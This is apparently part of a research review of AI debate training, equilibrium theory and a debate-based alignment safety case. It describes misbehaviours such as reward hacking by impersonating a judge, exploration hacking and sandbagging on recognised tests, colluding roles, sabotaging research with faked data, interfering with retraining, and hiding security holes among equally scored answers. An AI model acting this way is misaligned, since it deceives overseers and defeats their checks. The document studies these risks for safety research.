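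Recent experiments, mostly on tasks other than debate, approximate this equilibrium in different ways. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), the leader and follower both start from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The follower gets a learning rate 2.5 times as high instead of extra updates, and it sees the leader's actual response, so it can react to that response and not only to the leader's probabilities of giving each one. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a leader of the same size did worse than a model trained with a method that aims for a Nash equilibrium. A leader with three billion parameters was still improving when training stopped after 2,000 steps because of limited computing power.

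*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) uses alternating updates and claims that training would reach a Stackelberg equilibrium if it converged. But it describes this equilibrium as a point where neither side can improve given the other's behaviour, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The two equilibria can differ when the game is not zero-sum.

The choice of schedule may matter less in some settings. *HARL-A* (2025), a framework for training opposing teams of simulated robots, supports both alternating and simultaneous updates. Alternating updates generally gave stable learning curves, but simultaneous updates also produced meaningful behaviour.

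A fixed ratio of updates relies on a guess about how fast the follower learns. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive schedule for training a model against a learned critic, which predicts whether an attempt at a puzzle will succeed. With the critic frozen, the model soon learned to fool it. The critic's score for the training batch rose from about 3 to over 80, while the true success rate fell from 78% to zero. In the adaptive version, the critic gets extra training steps whenever its accuracy at ranking the model's recent attempts falls below a threshold. Designers could train an estimator by the same rule, although the critic here is not an opponent with its own interests.

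Li and colleagues write that in practice, training for dominant-strategy equilibria is much more stable and tractable than training for Stackelberg equilibria. They report no experiment on this, but their protocol gives some reason to expect it. Bob's part is a fixed calculation, so a developer can program it and train only Alice. But her training signal may be weak. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, a lie may make her lose only one debate in 64.

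### Guan and Hou's experiment

Guan and Hou call their 2026 experiment the first end-to-end implementation of prover-estimator debate. In the main version, the prover and the estimator both started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with one billion parameters, and then trained as separate copies. The debates concerned multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Training ran for up to 100 iterations:

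1. The two models held three full debates about each claim in a batch.
2. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, two much stronger language models, stood in for the human judge and labelled subclaims as true or false. At the end of a debate, the label came from a majority vote over several checks.
3. The estimator trained to lower its Brier score, which is the squared difference between its probability and the label (1 for true, 0 for false).
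4. In every fifth iteration, the prover trained too. Its reward favoured subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and arguments that led to the correct final answer. A penalty discouraged it from moving far from the original model.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's Brier score did not reach some of the worst values seen in a comparison without training, but it fluctuated without steadily improving. The estimator's accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. The prover's distance from the original model hardly changed, and Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

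Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. The estimator's score still fluctuated heavily, and the prover's reward hovered around zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the first subclaim did not properly represent the original claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first.

Some of the measurements are also hard to interpret. In the comparison without training, a few episodes got a perfect Brier score of zero because the estimator failed to give a valid probability. An accuracy of 60% is hard to judge without knowing how many subclaims were true, since always answering "true" would score the same if 60% of them were. Guan and Hou also describe two other baselines, a single model that answers directly and an ordinary two-player debate, but their results section doesn't compare final-answer accuracy across the methods.

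### What the experiment shows about the equilibrium

The results don't fit well with either behavior in the abstract, which describes agents that "exploit estimator weaknesses or collapse into non-informative equilibria". The prover hardly changed, so it had not learned to exploit anything, and uninformative play is an equilibrium only if neither player could do better. The prover had at most 20 updates, since training ran for 100 iterations and updated it once every five. By comparison, the leader that was still improving in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* had trained for 2,000 steps.

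The follower also had a different goal from Bob's in the theory, minimising its own average error rather than Alice's payoff. Suppose a claim has five subclaims. An estimator that is off by 10 percentage points on each adds 0.01 to its Brier score. One that is right about four and off by 20 points on the fifth adds only 0.008, but an Alice who always picks the fifth earns twice as much from her bet as she would against the first estimator. The theory also lets Bob query Alice's strategy, whereas this estimator was given only the passage and the debate.

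Training on labels should have made the estimator's task easier than it would be in a real debate, where a human judge could not label every subclaim. The estimator still did not improve, which suggests that, apart from any strategic behavior, it had trouble judging the subclaims or the labels were too noisy.

The theorem also requires stable arguments, and Guan and Hou did not measure stability. If the subclaims drift from the claim they are meant to support, correct answers to them don't settle the claim, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

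Guan and Hou conclude that the failures are structural and not just a matter of scale, but the larger models are weak evidence for this. The eight-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 iterations, which would be only 24 prover updates on the same schedule. Guan and Hou list small models, little computing power and shallow debates among their limitations, and they tested no deliberately obfuscated arguments. They caution against reading the results as a refutation of prover-estimator debate.

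They propose first making the judge's labels reliable, then collecting coherent arguments and training the estimator on them until it is well calibrated. The prover would then train against a frozen estimator. Only after that would the two train together, with many estimator updates for each prover update. The frozen stage could show whether the prover can learn at all, but not whether honesty earns more reward than lying, because an estimator that never adapts may reward lying.

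### Other debaters trained in unequal roles

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment at Google DeepMind that had more success with a simpler game. It trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics to play both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker, frozen model judged each debate eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. Alice spoke first but was not a Stackelberg leader, because both roles shared the same weights and learned in every training step. For stability, training with the critic used a quarter of the learning rate used without one.

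| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy was small and less certain than reported, because the analysis counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The more important difference came later in training, when Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic. Without one, she learned tricks such as writing comments that impersonated the judge, and her accuracy fell while her reward rose.

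Experimental results conflict on whether the critic has to learn. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that training with a frozen critic gave results similar to or worse than training without a critic. In a 2026 experiment that involved no training, the research group Arcadia Alignment found almost no benefit from a better critic. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker model scored every pair. The researchers then calculated how a proposer would choose among the solutions if the critic picked strong critiques of each one. This is a small leader-follower game, since the critic responds separately to every choice the proposer could make. Picking strong critiques made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy compared with using an unselected critique.

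The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment does not consider the result conclusive. The difference in method may also explain the disagreement, because training can teach a model a trick that works on every question, whereas selecting the best of several solutions to one question can't. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did.

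A critic also has to be skilled enough to help the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, without training, debate about code and logic problems helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains critics for this ability directly by rewarding them for correct answers, especially where the models that answered first were wrong. This training uses known answers and the players cooperate, so it doesn't test whether an opponent can make honesty more rewarding than dishonesty.

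### Testing a trained prover with a new estimator

Bad results from debate training can mean that training never reached an equilibrium or that the equilibrium rewards the wrong behaviour. Guan and Hou's results suggest the first. Kenton and colleagues saw something closer to the second when they did not limit the length of critiques. Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. More training would probably have made him better at this. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by adding length limits of up to 150 words.

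To tell the two apart, researchers can freeze the trained prover and train a new estimator against it, using the zero-sum payoff. If the prover's payoff falls a lot, the old estimator was far from a best response. Suppose ρ = 2 and d = 3, so that an honest prover earns 0.0625. A prover that earns 0.1 against the estimator it trained with appears to have succeeded, but its payoff might fall to 0.03 against a new estimator. If the new estimator is as good as the one in the soundness theorem, a payoff of 0.03 guarantees only that the prover is right on at least 46% of questions.

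The prover's side is harder to test, because a leader has to compare strategies by how well they do after the follower adapts. On questions with known answers, researchers could build a prover that argues for the truth, train a separate estimator against it, and compare the truthful prover's payoff with the trained prover's.

| Effect of a new estimator on the trained prover's payoff | Does the honest prover earn more after its own estimator has trained? | Trained prover's answers | Likely explanation |
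|---|---|---|---|
| Large drop | Too early to compare | Right or wrong | The old estimator was not best-responding |
| Little change | Yes | Often wrong | The prover has not found its best strategy |
| Little change | No | Often wrong | The game rewards wrong answers |
| Little change | No | Mostly right | The result agrees with the theorem |

In the third case, at least one of the theorem's conditions has probably failed. Researchers can check stability by calculating how sensitive each claim is to errors in its subclaims, which is easy when there are few subclaims. They can test whether the prover can answer correctly by asking it about each subclaim separately, and compare the judge's verdicts with known answers.

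Kenton and colleagues ran two experiments similar to the new-estimator test. In the first, they played checkpoints against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Both roles improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling. This suggests that training had settled, but it doesn't rule out that a new critic would do better. In the second, they froze Alice and trained Bob with known answers, whereas an estimator test would use the game's own payoff. Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions, but made only slow progress at convincing the judge of the right verdict.

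Kim and Lee already train new opponents in their prover-verifier game. In every round, they reset the translators and the verifier to their original parameters. Each new verifier trains on a mixture of translators from all the rounds so far, with each round's translators given twice the weight of the previous round's.

The new-estimator test can require a lot of data. In the three-level example with ε = 0.02, the theorem allows a slack of only 0.00125. If payoffs have a standard deviation of about 0.5 across debates, it takes 160,000 debates to reduce the standard error of the mean to that level. A large gain by the new estimator would take far fewer debates to detect.

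A new estimator that gains nothing may have failed to learn, which can make a poor strategy look like an equilibrium. In Guan and Hou's experiment, the estimator hardly improved even with direct labels, and a new one might fail in the same way. Researchers can check for this by also training the new estimator against a prover with a known weakness, such as one that always picks a false subclaim and says its probability is too high. If the estimator doesn't learn to lower its probabilities for the subclaims this prover picks, its failure to gain against the real prover isn't evidence of an equilibrium.

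## The debate safety case: from an equilibrium theorem to a claim about a deployed system

Even if tests suggest that debate training has reached an equilibrium, a developer still has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the trained system is safe to use in a particular setting. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving outlined one for a debate-trained system in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They don't think current techniques can support the whole argument, and they use the sketch to identify the missing evidence.

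Their system is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Each task would take a person 5 to 15 days. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is sabotage, such as a paper with faked data. The developer must defend four claims:

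| Claim | Proposed evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | A proof that efficient equilibrium strategies exist, and signs that training has levelled off | The model may be holding back |
| In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong on at most a share ε′ of questions | A theorem about the protocol, and tests of human judges | Unstable arguments and consistent human errors |
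| In use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε | Continued training | Training corrects mistakes only afterwards |
| An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | Analysis of how the agent could do harm | Errors may cluster |

An equilibrium theorem supports only the second claim, and only the part of it that concerns the debaters' incentives.

### Why a local equilibrium is not enough

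Training can stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change to the weights helps either player. In a global equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching to any other available policy. The error bound needs a global equilibrium because its proof compares Alice's payoff with what she would get by being honest, and the honest policy may be very different from hers.

In prover-estimator debate with ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 0.0625. Suppose she has settled on a way of arguing that earns 0.03. To become honest, she would have to learn to build stable arguments, and she would earn only 0.01 while she was still bad at it. Training that follows small improvements would leave her at 0.03, where she could be wrong on more than half of the questions.

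Training can also stall because a player never tries the better strategy. Suppose Bob would make a winning objection once in a million debates. If training lasts 100,000 debates, there is about a 90% chance that he never makes it, in which case training can't reinforce it.

In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids such strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A model that plays both roles could give a false answer as Alice and then, as Bob, leave out the counterargument that would expose it. Buhl and colleagues guess that this is the main obstacle to a global equilibrium, but say this is mostly a hunch.

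They therefore want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model is not giving up much reward. For example, developers could sample many objections from a trusted model and check whether the best ones earn more than Bob's. This only works if the trusted model can find the objections. Developers could also use a version of the new-estimator test, in which Bob trains further against a frozen Alice. But a Bob who deliberately holds back can also do so during this training. He might even play well against the deliberately weak prover used to check that he can learn, if he recognises that check as a test.

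A commenter on UK AISI's forum version of the sketch argued that a complete solution would have to make a model reveal anything it knows that people can verify, even an arbitrary password. The commenter considered this almost as hard as aligning the model, and also doubted that anyone could tell when the debaters play well enough, since more training would probably always improve them.

### How good the opponent has to be

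For Alice, the second objection matters less, because developers can work out her minimum accuracy from her payoff if they know how close Bob is to a best response. Suppose she earns R, and the Bob in the soundness theorem would reduce this by g. With η as the theorem's margin, the share of questions she answers correctly is at least

(R − g − η) × ρ^(d+1).

For ρ = 2, d = 3, R = 0.06 and η = 0.00125, this gives:

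| Bob's shortfall g | Share of answers guaranteed correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 78% |
| 0.03 | 46% |

Guaranteeing an error rate of 1% when Alice earns 0.0625 requires g + η to be at most 0.000625. That is half the slack in the earlier new-estimator example, so measuring payoffs this precisely takes four times as many debates, or 640,000.

Exploration hacking by Alice therefore lowers her payoff, so the developer can see the problem. When Bob holds back instead, Alice's payoff rises and she looks more honest than she is. The only visible warning is then a payoff well above 0.0625, which no Alice could earn against a good Bob.

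A protocol with a fixed honest strategy for each player makes the developer's task easier. Doubly-efficient debate still needs a Bob who objects to lies, but his honest strategy stays the same when Alice changes, so the developer can test him on planted errors. In the newer protocol of Li and colleagues, the developer can program Bob directly. In the earlier example, a lie loses at least one debate in 64, so an Alice who loses at most one in 6,400 is wrong on at most 1% of questions, provided that the judge is reliable. With a Stackelberg guarantee, the developer instead has to show that Bob was close to a best response to this particular Alice.

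The sketch appeared before the theorem and defines equilibrium differently. Buhl and colleagues require that neither debater could earn more by switching to another policy, which is a Nash equilibrium. If training reached such an equilibrium among the policies the theorem allows, the theorem would apply, because any other policy would earn Alice no more against her current Bob, and a Bob who adapted to it could only reduce her payoff.

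However, such a pair may not exist. In the invented game with two hiding places, one player always wants to switch if both use fixed policies. But honesty is optimal for Alice if she leads and Bob can see her choice. The first claim should therefore specify an equilibrium in which Alice leads, because the Nash version may require training to reach an equilibrium that doesn't exist.

### Models with preferences of their own

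These theorems assume that the players try to maximise the game's reward, but a model that hacks exploration gives up reward for something it prefers. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies agents that maximise the sum of the reward and a private payoff unknown to the designer. In its model, agents can pretend to be less capable than they are, but not more capable.

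This makes the incentive in the debate above fragile. Against a good Bob, honesty is worth about 0.0625 more to Alice than lying, so if a particular false result is worth 0.1 to her, she lies. Doubling all the rewards would make her honest. If the false result is worth 1, the designer has to multiply them by more than 16.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that rewards can overcome private preferences under strong conditions. Several agents report their types, which include their preferences, abilities and beliefs about one another. The designer scores each report by how well the beliefs in it predict the other agents' reports. The designer also uses the reward to cancel the agent's private payoff from the intended action, and forbids all other actions. In an example with two agents, an honest report raises the expected score by 2/9. If a false report could gain an agent at most 1 in private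 payoff, multiplying the scores by 4.5 offsets that gain.

A debate developer could hardly meet these conditions, which require knowing what each possible type believes and recognising every forbidden action. Debate is meant for cases where people can't recognise bad answers. The result also shows only that honesty is one equilibrium, and there may be many others. Bergemann and colleagues leave stronger results, which could deter collusion, to future work. Their agents still value reward alongside their private payoff, but a model might care about reward only because of how training will change it. Larger rewards may not make such a model more honest.

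In another of their results, a weak monitor chooses how to reward a stronger agent. The monitor knows the agent's bias but has a bias of its own. The designer offers the monitor a menu of reward schemes, one for each possible bias of the agent. If the monitor picks a scheme that doesn't match the agent's bias, the agent sometimes takes an extreme action that the monitor dislikes, so the monitor does best by picking the matching scheme. The designer needs only a limit on the monitor's bias, but the monitor has to know exactly what the agent wants, which is much more than Bob could be expected to know about Alice.

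### What a one per cent error rate allows

Suppose the first two claims hold and the agent is wrong 1% of the time. Over 10,000 outputs, that allows 100 errors. The theorem averages over questions, so the errors could be spread evenly or concentrated on the 100 questions that matter most.

Suppose the 10,000 outputs are actions in 100 research runs of 100 actions each, and sabotaging a paper takes five bad actions in the same run.

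| How the 100 errors fall | Runs with at least five errors |
|---|---|
| One in each run | 0 |
| Independently at random | about 0.3 on average |
| Five in each of 20 runs | 20 |

UK AISI's research agenda notes that standard learning theory treats a model's errors as random, while in the worst case for safety the model controls where they occur. Errors can also cluster without intent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training pressure concentrates an automated researcher's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Models with the same weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, in which case a developer who counts their agreeing results as independent evidence will be overconfident.

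Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it can be. But to show that the agent won't make too many errors in one run, they propose calculating the expected number, which doesn't limit how many errors any single run contains. An average of one error per run guarantees only that at most a fifth of runs contain five or more. To guarantee that at most one run in 1,000 does, the error rate would have to be 0.005%.

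### Continued training and settings that tolerate errors

The sketch addresses changing conditions by continuing to train the agent while it is in use. Debates evaluate every answer and action, and the developers update the model after every k steps with the same reward as before. Because training never stops, an agent that behaves well only during training would keep behaving well.

The theory behind this bounds the total loss compared with an aligned system. If one decision can cost at most L, the loss over T decisions grows no faster than

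L × k × √T + L × ε′ × T,

apart from constant factors. The first term is the cost of adapting to new conditions between updates. The second is the cost of the errors that remain in equilibrium. For k = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, the two terms are equal after a million decisions. From then on, the remaining errors make up most of the bound, and continued training with the same reward doesn't remove them.

Retraining also comes after the damage, so L has to be small. The offline datacentre and an extra check on each finished paper are meant to keep it small. In this check, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper has an even chance of passing each debate independently, it passes ten in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. But if it passes because of a blind spot in the judge, it will probably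 pass all ten.

The datacentre is not a complete answer either. Continued training may make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do harm. The agent might also interfere with the training or the reset. A reset clears the datacentre's memory but not the agent's weights, so different runs could follow the same plan without communicating. In the forum discussion, one of the sketch's authors agreed that the fourth claim was its weakest part, especially because the agent might persuade people to abandon the precautions.

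*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from established safety engineering, which deals with hazards throughout a system's life. Buhl and colleagues do choose the setting before training begins, but they analyse only research sabotage and leave malicious code and escape from the datacentre to separate arguments.

Where a single mistake could be disastrous, they suggest holding debates about many candidate actions before the agent takes one. They expect this to reduce the risk but not to solve the problem.

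### When human judges are consistently wrong

The second claim also requires good human judgement. Buhl and colleagues define a correct result using an imagined process that follows every branch of an argument to the end and asks a judge about each one. Debate is supposed to reach the same result by following a single branch. Irving therefore divides the safety question into whether the full process would be safe even with small errors, and whether debate training reaches one of the full process's safe results. Human biases can make even the full process unsafe.

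Random errors by judges should average out during training, but the debaters learn to exploit consistent ones. The sketch also uses a model to simulate the human judges, and this model could add its own errors.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes letting Bob overrule some human answers. Suppose people are wrong on at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which. Bob chooses a rule that marks up to 1% of questions as unreliable. If the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any other. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument survives errors on up to 1% of questions. Irving is less sure what happens when their computing power is limited.

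The rule would be far too long to write down, so Irving uses a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. The protocol asks Cliff whether to reject each answer and resets him after every question, so he can't adapt his rule to the debate. It also tests Cliff on sample questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many answers. Alice knows what Cliff will do, so the order of commitment matters again. Suppose she could prove her claim with any of three experiments, and Bob can mark the decisive question for only one. If he commits first, she uses one of the other two. If she had to commit first, he would mark the one she chose.

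The proposal depends on which questions the 1% refers to. Suppose people normally face 100,000 different questions equally often and are wrong on 1,000 of them. Trained debaters could steer almost every debate towards those 1,000, so judges who are normally 99% accurate could be wrong nearly every time. Developers could instead apply the limit to the questions that come up in debates, but then they would have to assume people are 99% accurate on these unusual questions. A commenter on the safety case worried that people might give confused answers to such questions or need a lot of time for philosophical reflection.

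Bob can also use his power to block true claims. In the comments on Irving's proposal, a reader pointed out that the questions relevant to one claim may be a tiny share of all questions, so Bob could reject the answers to all of them. The reader also asked how anyone could measure the human error rate without knowing the right answers. One reply was that larger teams of experts could provide better answers for comparison. Another was to raise the limit until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly, but a limit chosen this way may be too low for safety.

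### Choosing among equally good answers

Many tasks have several correct answers that earn the same reward, and even with perfect judges and an error rate of zero, an equilibrium doesn't determine which one the agent gives. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between two equally good ways to write a piece of code, and one particular combination of choices creates a security hole. If the agent wants the hole, it can pick that combination every time without giving any answer that Bob could expose as wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see a similar risk within debates, because Alice could hide information in her subclaims.

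They point to a 2025 proposal by Pfau and Irving, which uses another zero-sum game to make the choice unpredictable:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some answers as harmful.
2. Alice gives an answer without seeing the test.
3. If her answer passes, she wins.
4. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that passes and scores about as well.

In equilibrium, players with unlimited computing power randomise. Alice gives each of the highest-scoring answers equally often, because Bob would target any answer she favoured. In the coding example, she now produces the security hole only once in 1,024 attempts. Here Bob has to hide his choice from Alice, since she could otherwise avoid the answers that fail his test. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Alice's honesty depends on Bob being able to see her strategy.

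Pfau and Irving don't know how well the game works for players with limited computing power. Their argument for safety also assumes that every harmful answer has a harmless counterpart that scores about as well. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's answers are harmless. That helps if an attack needs many coordinated choices. But if one bad answer is enough, an agent that is harmful up to half the time is far too dangerous to use.
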